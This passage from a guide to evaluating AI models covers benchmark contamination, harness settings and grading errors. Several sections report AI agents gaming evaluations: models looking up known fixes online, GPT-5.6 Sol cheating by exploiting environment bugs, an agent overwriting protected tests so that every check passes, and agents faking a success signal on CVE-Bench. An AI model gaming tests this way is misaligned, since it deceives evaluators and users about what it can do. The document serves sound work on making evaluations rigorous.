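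GSM8K does less well on the second, *measure only the phenomenon*, because a model can reason correctly and then multiply wrongly. Cobbe and colleagues trained their models to use a calculator to avoid such errors, but the benchmark itself didn't include one, so other evaluators could test models without it and get scores that weren't comparable. Bean and colleagues suggest asking for an expression, such as 3 × 2 × 2 × 52, and letting the scoring software calculate the result. The form of the answer can affect scores even more than the arithmetic. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a small model to give the final number without writing out its steps, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2% on the same kind of problem.

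To *construct a representative dataset*, Cobbe and colleagues hired people to write the problems and avoided problems that differed only in superficial details. They compared workers' answers and estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems had serious errors. Bean and colleagues would add reworded versions of the problems, because models can be sensitive to phrasing. The fourth recommendation, to *acknowledge the limitations of reusing datasets*, did not apply because all the problems were new.

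GSM8K did little to *prepare for contamination*. Bean and colleagues recommend holding back some problems and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find and remove the benchmark from their training data. On the sixth recommendation, to *use statistical methods to compare models*, GSM8K does better than most benchmarks, with a large sample and standard deviations over repeated runs. It did not *conduct an error analysis*, which sorts the models' mistakes by type, but later researchers did and used the results to improve their methods.

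The last recommendation is to *justify construct validity*. Cobbe and colleagues explained how their problems improved on earlier collections, but not how solving them relates to reasoning in general. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but that its meaning becomes unclear when people use it as evidence of "logical reasoning".

A correct answer to a new problem shows that a model can usually turn a short story into the right sequence of calculations, but not that the steps were sound, because the grader checks only the final number. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) extends the point to much harder benchmarks with numerical or symbolic answers, which don't explicitly test reasoning either.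 A model could get such answers from memory or by a shortcut.

### What wrong answers show about reasoning

To try to settle the matter, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates in *GSM-Symbolic* and produced 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The reasoning stayed the same, so a model that really reasoned should have done equally well. They tested 25 models and reported lower scores on the new versions. In a separate test, they added a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. For the letter problem, an example would be "one of the three pages is shorter than the others." Accuracy fell by up to 65%. They suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

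Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the models on the first kind of change. Using the same type of regression as AI 800-3, they found a statistically significant effect for only eight, before any correction for the number of models tested. They also found that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. After they adjusted for the larger numbers, the effect was no longer significant for four of the eight.

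Different prompts then suggested different causes for the failures, most of which would have looked identical in a table of scores. One small model, phi-2, did significantly worse on the new versions until the researchers let it write Python code to do the calculations, so its problem was probably arithmetic. Another, gemma-2b, improved on the new versions relative to the originals when the prompt made it list the given quantities first, which suggests it had been losing track of them. For two models, Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except that the models were repeating patterns from training.

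This weakens the general claim that the models couldn't reason, but it doesn't refute it. A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real. With only 100 original problems, a model that gets 80% right has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a fall of a few points is easy to miss. Długosz and colleagues also tested only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and they didn't repeat the test with irrelevant clauses. Failures on that test are harder to explain away, because deciding which facts matter is arguably part of reasoning about a word problem, whereas multiplying large numbers is not.

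### Contamination

Researchers can look for contamination by changing the numbers in old problems or by writing entirely new ones, as Zhang and colleagues did for GSM1k. To make the comparison with GSM8K fair, they matched the number of steps in its problems and the size of the answers, which reduced their set to 1,205 problems. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier.

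Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and almost all the Phi and Mistral models did worse. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text also tended to have larger drops, as one would expect if they had partly memorised it. But the leading models of 2024 did about equally well on both sets. Bean and colleagues cite the drops as a likely sign of contamination without mentioning this exception.

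The leading developers may have filtered their training data better, or their models may have been good enough to solve the new problems even if they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of the problem, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A contaminated model could still have some of the ability. Phi-2's accuracy was 6% lower on the new problems, but it still solved more than half of them.

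In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, flawed tests in many of the hardest tasks and contamination. OpenAI first noticed the contamination when GPT-5.2, one of its models, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's staff had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. Information about future releases isn't available to someone working on a company's private code, so this kind of success is weak evidence of how well the model would do there.

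OpenAI then looked for contamination in three models: a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, it gave another model, GPT-5, the description, the tests and the *reference fix* (the change that the project's own programmers had made). GPT-5 had 15 turns to elicit task-specific information from the target model, and it could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much of this information appeared. Since GPT-5 could have leaked the answer in its questions, a second judge checked the strongest cases for leaks, and OpenAI's staff read the examples before publishing them.

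All three models could reproduce the reference fix or details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 gave the exact change to Django's login code after seeing a fragment of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced a reference fix from little more than the task's ID.

These tests are strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but they don't measure how much this raised the scores. A model that can recall a fix under persistent questioning may not use it when working on the task. The 31 suspicious successes make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. To estimate the full effect, OpenAI would need new tasks of matched difficulty, as Scale AI had for arithmetic.

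### Held-out and private tasks

Builders can hold back part of a benchmark and compare each model's scores on the public and hidden parts. If they assigned tasks to the two parts at random, a large gap suggests contamination. But this works only if the hidden tasks were never public. Hiding half of SWE-bench Verified would have achieved little, because the fixes were already online.

Privately written tasks avoid that problem. OpenAI cites its benchmark GDPval, where experts in different fields write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results, but admits that this takes a lot of resources. Even simple arithmetic problems are expensive to produce, as Scale AI kept only 57% of those its annotators wrote. In the meantime, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer public benchmark where the same probing found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

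Private tasks can also leak during testing. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the evaluator has to send the developer the questions. Zhang and colleagues thought developers typically don't train on such data, but kept some extra problems out of the benchmark in case they were wrong. NIST (2026) took a different approach in July, launching a programme that tests volunteered models on hidden data in a closed environment. NIST says the first three tasks involve analysing images.

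Keeping a benchmark private also hinders research, because outside researchers can't look for wrong answers in it, see which kinds of task it leaves out or run their own experiments on it. Mirzadeh and colleagues pointed out that GSM1k was unavailable to other researchers. Zhang and colleagues had promised to release it by June 2025, or sooner if three open models with different origins reached 95%, and they recommend that other builders make a similar commitment. In the meantime, they published about 50 problems as examples, which is enough to judge what kind of arithmetic the benchmark tests but not to find mistakes in the other 1,150 or so.

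## Fixing the test conditions and the rules

Two evaluators can give the same model the same tasks and get very different scores, because the score also depends on the harness, how much time and text the model may use, and which methods the evaluator allows. An evaluation is well defined only if the evaluator states all of these conditions. If the software company reported its 62.5% without mentioning the 30-minute limit or the blocked internet, nobody else could reproduce the result.

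### What an evaluator has to state

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page is a good example of disclosure because it explains how the research organisation runs the benchmark. The prompt describes the problem, the tools and the budget, and tells the model not to change the tests. Without that instruction, a model might rename a function, update the tests to match, and then fail because Epoch grades with the original tests. The model can use a command line and file editors. It may read and write up to 2 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), plus 20 million that it rereads from memory. Epoch blocks network access and deletes each project's history after the bug report.

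Epoch also identifies the tasks it leaves out, which are 16 of the 500 that don't run reliably on its computers. Dropping them could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, and Epoch expects a far smaller effect because models had already solved 11 of the 16 in other runs.

The International Network lists further settings to record. One is temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, although outputs can vary even at zero. Others are reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before answering), the number of attempts, whether the developer's safeguards are on, and the *provider*, the company whose computers run the model.

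Evaluators often don't report their prompts and temperatures, which makes it hard to explain why their scores differ. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA-Diamond according to its developer, but averaged 55% over 16 runs by Epoch AI. Epoch suspected that the settings differed but couldn't identify the cause without those details.

The evaluation also needs a rule for scoring refusals and crashes. A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, so counting refusals as failures in a test of dangerous capabilities would underestimate the model. But for a customer who will use the model with its safeguards on, a refusal is a failure.

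Suppose a model would answer 80% of questions correctly, but connection failures crash a quarter of its attempts at random. It scores 60% if the evaluator counts crashes as failures and 80% if the evaluator drops them. Dropping them works here only because the crashes are unrelated to difficulty. If long attempts crash more often, dropping crashes removes the hardest tasks and inflates the score. Rerunning the crashed attempts is usually better.

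### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it in September 2026 and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

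It used two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the developer designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations by *compaction*, which replaces earlier material with a summary. Astra's best scores were 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter.

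| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort levels. The gap is 36 points when both are run at max effort and 45 when both are run at high. Changing the reasoning effort moves the score by up to 45 points on the Standard harness but by only about three on the Provider Adapter, so an evaluator who had used only the Provider Adapter would have concluded that effort hardly matters.

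Some of the smaller differences may be chance, since ARC Prize uses a single run. Its testing policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, but every Astra run in the table cost more than $17,000, so readers can't rely on the policy to know what budget the model had.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already examined why the harness matters so much, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest part of the game record once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping the oldest part. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. OpenAI gives no separate score for each change,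 so it isn't clear which one helped more. OpenAI also has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra point the same way.

Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the technology news site TNW admits that it made this comparison too. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, so its gain over Sol was 55 points instead of 92.

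### Prompts, harnesses and providers

Some settings matter much less. Epoch AI compared four software libraries for running GPQA-Diamond, which has only 198 questions, and found that they used different prompts and default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. Epoch then tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, and got average scores from 74% to 80%.

The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reported this range as an effect of the configuration. But Epoch found that the differences were not statistically significant, and it saw similar variation when it changed nothing. A score of 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so a six-point gap is weak evidence that one prompt or model is better than another.

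The harness has a larger effect on agents' scores because it supplies the tools as well as the prompt. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness shifted scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

The provider can matter even more for open models, which many companies host. The Decoder describes an Epoch chart in which GLM-4.6 scores about 80% on GPQA-Diamond with some providers and below 40% with others. Some providers rejected requests because there were too many, cut answers short, or allowed less text than they advertised. One never received the reasoning-effort setting, so gpt-oss performed equally well at all three levels. Epoch wanted to show how much trouble providers can cause, so it retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers, which it doesn't normally do for its published scores. The lowest scores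 are therefore a poor measure of what GLM-4.6 can do.

The International Network suggests trying a few tasks first and investigating any large difference from published scores. This can catch a faulty provider. But evaluators who keep adjusting their settings until they match the developer's score no longer have an independent measurement.

### Which methods count

Web access makes a coding test more realistic in one way, because programmers look things up all the time. But if the tasks are old bugs from public projects, the accepted fixes are online too. NIST calls it *solution contamination* when an agent solves a task with information that the evaluator didn't intend it to have and that it wouldn't have in the real setting. This can happen even with tasks newer than the model, so keeping tasks out of the training data doesn't prevent it.

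Whether web access is a problem depends on the tasks. The software company could allow web access if its programs are private, because nobody has published fixes for the faults it planted. For old public bugs, passing the tests is too loose a definition of success, so the evaluator has to add that the model must pass them without access to the accepted fix.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study for the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain measured the effect of such access. The main test was SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended after it gave up on SWE-bench Verified. An auditing model read 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, without seeing which had passed, and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known fix. It found that the agent had done so in 63% of the successful attempts.

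Jain then removed the projects' histories and blocked the internet, except for the sites that supply standard software packages. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 fell by less than a point. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Composer 2.5 beat Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points with open access but trailed it by 4.5 points under the restrictions.

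Opus 4.8's score fell much less than the 63% might suggest. If the model had been unable to solve any of the tasks where it looked up the fix, its score would have dropped to about 32%. It apparently could solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix, and perhaps more, because the restrictions also cut it off from ordinary documentation. Cursor has a commercial interest in the subject because it promotes its own benchmark based on private code, but Jain reported the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro for Cursor's own model.

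### Scoring attempts that break the rules

An evaluator who forbids a method also has to decide how to score attempts that use it. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness.

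Under its standard rule, METR counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted the same attempts as successes, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities.

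A simpler case shows what each rule assumes. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts and cheats in 30 of them. Of the other 70, 50 succeed and 20 fail. The score is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 71% if the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating. If the model had been unable to cheat, it would have scored between 50% and 80%, depending on how many of the 30 it could have completed properly. Discarding the 30 attempts assumes that they were about as hard as the others. METR had particular reason to doubt this approach, because it left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

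Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who needs the work done within the rules. But it gives only a lower bound on ability, and Jain's results suggest that this bound can be far too low, which matters most in a danger evaluation. A better solution is to fix the loophole and rerun the affected tasks, though this takes time and may reveal another loophole.

METR thinks prompts and the exact phrasing of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, and Jain saw more attempts to cheat when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. Evaluators should therefore put the rules in the prompt. They should also report how they looked for violations, because any cheating they miss counts as success under all three scoring rules.

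METR relied on other evidence, including the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### A common harness or the best one for each model

ARC Prize uses its Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that harness. OpenAI thinks comparisons should use the settings in its own products, because those are closest to how people use its models. Both positions are reasonable, but the two setups measure different things.

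A common harness makes scores comparable, but it may favour some models. For example, a harness that discards private reasoning disadvantages models trained to rely on it. Tailoring the harness to each model avoids this, but Epoch AI warns that evaluators may optimise for the test. The comparison then also depends on how much work went into each harness, so a model could score higher just because its developer had more engineers to work on it.

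To limit this risk, the International Network advises evaluators to tune prompts and settings on separate tasks from those for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. This is hard with a small benchmark. The software company has 40 tasks, so it would have only 8 to 12 left for the final test. With ten tasks, the standard error could be as high as 16 points, so the company would do better to write more tasks before tuning.

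The choice of harness should depend on the evaluation's purpose. A shared harness works well for comparing models. An evaluation of dangerous capabilities needs the best harness the evaluator can build or find, because an attacker won't stick to a standard one. A company choosing a coding tool should test each model in the product it would buy.

Tracking progress requires keeping the harness the same, or at least marking a clear break in the record when it changes. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. Epoch re-tested the most important models and now leaves the older results out of its default graph, because otherwise the upgrade would have looked like progress by the models.

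Evaluators who have the resources should run both kinds of harness and label the results by harness, as ARC Prize now does. If one model leads in both, the claim that it is better doesn't depend on the choice between them. If the order changes, the evaluator can only say which model is better in each harness.

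## Grading by fixed rules and tests

After choosing the tasks and test conditions, an evaluator decides how to grade the attempts. The cheapest grader is a fixed rule or a suite of software tests. It usually takes seconds, costs almost nothing per attempt, and gives the same attempt the same score every time.

Expert grading is slow by comparison. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, the First Proof project needed thirty referees to grade 39 mathematical proofs by AI systems, with two or three for each proof, and would have to repeat the work for every new system. People also disagree about what should pass. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who spent two days at Harvard grading AI proofs. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, but some proofs were borderline.

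### More questions or better grading

Anthropic advises its customers to choose many questions with slightly less accurate automatic grading over a few that people grade carefully. Whether this is right depends on how inaccurate the automatic grader is.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a share p of all the questions the evaluator might ask. If the grader rejects a share f of the right answers and accepts a share g of the wrong ones, then

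expected score = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

The number of questions doesn't appear in this formula, so asking more of them can't correct the grader's errors.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. If people grade 100 answers without mistakes, the standard error of the score is 4.9 percentage points. If software grades 2,000 answers, the standard error is 1.1 points. But if the software rejects 14% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, the expected score is 51.6%, which is 8.4 points too low. Perfect hand grading of 34 answers has a standard error of 8.4 points, so grading more than 34 answers this way is more accurate, on average, than grading any number with the software.

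If the software rejected only 2% of correct answers, its score would be 1.2 points too low, and the 2,000 questions would be the better choice. Anthropic's advice is sound once the evaluator has checked that the grader's error is small. Anthropic tells customers to test how reliably a language model grades before using it at scale, but it gives no such warning about grading by code, which it ranks as the most reliable method. Several audits have since found large errors in code-based graders.

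### Multiple choice

In a multiple-choice test, the model picks an option and software compares it with the answer key. A false fail usually means that the key is wrong or the software couldn't find the choice in the model's reply. False passes are more common because the model can pick the right option without being able to answer the question.

A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly without knowing the answer, either by guessing or by using clues in the options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to choose between the options without seeing the question. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, it got 39% right, compared with 25% for guessing. MMLU-Pro has ten options, which should make guessing harder, but the small model got 41%.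 GPT-4 Turbo had written the extra wrong options, and they seem to have been easy to distinguish from the right answers.

This shows that the clues exist, but models may not rely on them when they can read the question. Chandak and colleagues made a more direct comparison on MATH, a set of competition problems. They gave one model the hardest problems both with and without answer options, then used a rule-based checker on its free answers to determine which problems it could solve. They used Scott's π, a statistic similar to kappa and on the same scale, to measure how well the multiple-choice results agreed with the checker's. Agreement was only 0.26, and 85% of the multiple-choice errors were false passes, in which the model chose the right option for a problem it couldn't solve without options.

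They also tried showing the model one option at a time and asking whether it was correct. To pass, the model had to accept the right option and reject all the others. Accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from free answers, because the false passes and false fails nearly cancelled out. But π was still only 0.43. An evaluator who compared only the averages would have thought the method accurate, although it often misjudged individual problems and might be far off for another model.

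Chandak and colleagues recommend *answer matching*. The model being tested answers without seeing the options, and a second language model checks whether the answer means the same as the reference answer. This check is easier than judging correctness without a reference. On selected questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, recent models doing the check agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Removing the options lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by more than 20% and changed the ranking of the models. Answer matching didn't cost more than multiple choice, because models write longer replies when they see the options.

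But many multiple-choice questions become too vague or have several right answers once their options are removed. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half for these reasons, which raised the share of science and mathematics among the remaining questions. They also didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving a vague answer or listing several. They suggest reporting a multiple-choice score as well, so that a score that is unusually high only on answer matching would raise suspicion.

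### Matching answers and expressions

A rule-based checker finds the final answer in the model's reply, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the key. If the checker looks for the word "Answer:" and the prompt never mentions this, a model that writes "so the total is 624" may fail at the first step. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites a case where unstated assumptions about format lowered measured performance by 5.3%. It recommends stating the format in the prompt and then counting replies that don't follow it as failures. This suits a customer whose software needs the format, but it means that a test of mathematical reasoning also measures whether the model follows formatting instructions.

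A looser rule passes any reply that contains the right answer. This avoids failing some correct replies, but it also passes replies that don't give the right answer as their answer. If the right answer is 12, the rule passes "the answer is not 12" and a list of every number from 1 to 100.

Mathematical answers need a further step because the same value can be written in many forms. Software for *symbolic equivalence* reads both answers as algebra and checks whether one can be turned into the other, so that (x + 1)² matches x² + 2x + 1. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers on 8,000 answers to problems from four datasets, using GPT-4o to label which answers were correct. On a sample of 1,000, GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with human labels (kappa = 0.93).

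More than 99% of the answers that the rule-based checkers accepted were right. But they accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset. Rules can fail to match 3 hours with 180 minutes, or an angle of 0.5π with 90°. *TinyV* (2025) found that right answers were most often rejected because of differences in language, formatting and notation.

In one false fail, a checker rejected 0.028672 as the answer to a probability problem, although the key gave the same number as a fraction, 448/15625. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports 52 false fails and no false passes among 500 answers from one model, which would lower the model's score by 10.4 points.

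These errors can also change which model ranks first. Huang and colleagues found more false fails for stronger models, because stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are harder for the rules to recognise. Suppose model A solves 60% of the problems and the checker rejects 14% of its right answers, while model B solves 55% and the checker rejects 5%. A scores 51.6% and B scores 52.3%, so the weaker model appears slightly better.

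When fixed rules reject right answers, a language model can recheck only the rejected ones. Huang and colleagues found that this raised the share of right answers accepted by about three percentage points, while more than 98% of accepted answers were still right. The language model's grading needs checking too. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such graders, language models tend to err towards accepting answers.

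Another remedy is to control the form of the answer. In FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems by expert mathematicians, the model submits a short Python function that returns the answer, and the prompt states the expected type of answer, such as a whole number or an algebraic expression. The grading software therefore doesn't have to search the reply for the answer or interpret notation.

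### The correction of FrontierMath

Even a perfect comparison with the answer key gives the wrong result if the problem or the key is wrong. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the flags, and by the time Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June, the figure had risen to 42%.

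Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in the three easier tiers, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4, the hardest. In total, Epoch corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, and 338 remain. Experts had written and vetted all 350, but a problem that takes a specialist hours or days to solve takes about as long to check properly.

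Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. Every model scored higher on the new version, as expected if most of the errors had caused false fails. Claude Fable 5, the leading model at the time, reached 87% on the easier tiers and 88% on Tier 4. The old version was a poor way to estimate how much hard mathematics the models could do, but a reasonable way to compare them, since their ranking hardly changed.

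### Unit tests and SWE-bench Verified

A coding task usually has more than one correct solution, so the grader runs *unit tests*, small programs that call parts of the code and check the results. The tests can give a false pass if they miss a fault, or a false fail if they check for something the task didn't require.

SWE-bench Verified uses two sets of tests for each task. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other passes on the original code and should still pass after the fix, which checks that the model hasn't broken anything else. The model isn't shown either set, and its code has to pass every test in both.

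OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing those that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One task asks for a change to pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, so that its diagrams show the declared types of variables. The project's programmers did this by adding a function called `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, but the task description never mentions the name, so a correct solution that calls the function anything else crashes the tests.

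In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One of these tasks concerns a function in the mathematics library SymPy that misses a solution to certain equations. The original programmers fixed three problems in a single change, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

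OpenAI audited tasks that o3 often failed, where unfair tests are most likely, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks mean that at least 16.4% of all 500 are flawed, and the share could be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362. If nobody could pass the 82 tasks fairly, a perfect programmer who had never seen the benchmark would score at most 83.6%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, so little further improvement was possible without contamination.

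Auditing failures also gives little information about false passes. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct fix. They report that this made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. A few bad tests can change the ranking when many models have similar scores.

### Why estimates of the error rate differ

Brand and Denain had estimated in June 2025 that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. Of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, they read 40 and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gives about 6% of the benchmark. They reached 10% by also assuming the same rate for tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved.

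Brand and Denain meant 10% as an upper limit, but OpenAI's minimum is well above it. The gap may be partly because OpenAI had more reviewers per task and looked at a different set of tasks, but deciding what counts as a flaw also takes judgement. In one task, the bug report mentions an error with negative hours, while the tests also check negative minutes. Brand and Denain counted this as a flaw, but one could argue that a good engineer would fix both. That argument doesn't apply to having to guess the name `get_annotation`.

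Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", although its page on the benchmark still gives the earlier estimate of 5% to 10%.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks than SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken.

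An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected each project, ran its tests and looked into how models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers formed an opinion on each task before seeing what the filter had found. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

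OpenAI describes four main kinds of flaw. Overly strict tests require details that the prompt doesn't specify, as in the pylint task. An underspecified prompt leaves out requirements that the tests enforce and that a programmer couldn't reasonably infer. Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass. A misleading prompt points the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests.

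Low-coverage tests cause false passes, and the two reviews disagreed most about them. The engineers judged them the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with only 4.1% in the agents' review. They are also harder to spot than overly strict tests, which cause puzzling failures that someone may investigate. The 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag received no further review and may contain more low-coverage tests.

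The scores are also evidence that something was wrong. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By the engineers' count, about 180 tasks were broken mainly for reasons other than low coverage. A model could pass the other 551 (75.4%) either fairly or because the tests were weak, so a model that passes 80.3% must also have passed at least 36 of the 180. It may have guessed the unstated requirements, remembered the original fix or looked it up, as Jain found Claude Opus 4.8 often did on this benchmark.

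Both benchmarks have problems because their builders judged every possible solution with tests that programmers had written, often after a long discussion with colleagues, to check one particular change. OpenAI now recommends that experienced developers write new tasks for testing models. The software company in the running example did this with its 40 programs, so it could write its tests and complaints to match.

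### Random inputs and protected tests

Evaluators can also test code by *fuzzing*, which runs the code on many automatically generated inputs and compares the results with those of a trusted program. This covers more cases than a person could write by hand, but only if the inputs vary in the ways that matter. For example, a function might be required to return positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. If every test input is negative, a program that always returns zero will pass.

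KernelBench tests whether models can write fast code for graphics processors. Its fuzzer, which generates test inputs, varied the numbers but not the shape of the data or its layout in memory, and such code often fails when those change. Zhu and colleagues re-examined a set of solutions and found that the benchmark had overestimated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points.

An agent that can access the tests may be able to change them. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite the files without the password, replace every test with a check that 1 equals 1, and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

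### Checking the final state

When the task is to do something, such as book a flight or edit a website, the grader can compare the final state of a database, file system or web page with the state a successful agent would have left.

τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, shows how this can produce false passes. In some tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct final state is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, and it passes 38% of the airline tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, which could look up bookings and read the rules, passed only 35%.

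The evaluator could fix this by pairing each forbidden request with a similar one that the rules allow. If the agent gets credit only for handling both correctly, an agent that always refuses will score zero.

False passes also occur when the grader checks for a sign of success instead of success itself. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. One kind of attack makes a database pause when the answer to a yes-or-no question about hidden data is yes, so the attacker can learn the answer from the delay. The grader checked the database's log for the pause command, but an agent could put the command in the log without the database running it. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated measured performance by 32.5 percentage points.

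False fails occur when the environment changes or the agent succeeds in a way the evaluator didn't foresee. OSWorld, which tests how well agents use a computer, included tasks on live websites. By 2025, changes to these sites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, because the grader looked for parts of pages that had moved or disappeared. This lowered the leading open-source agent's score on those tasks by 28 points. Using a saved copy of each website would have prevented this.

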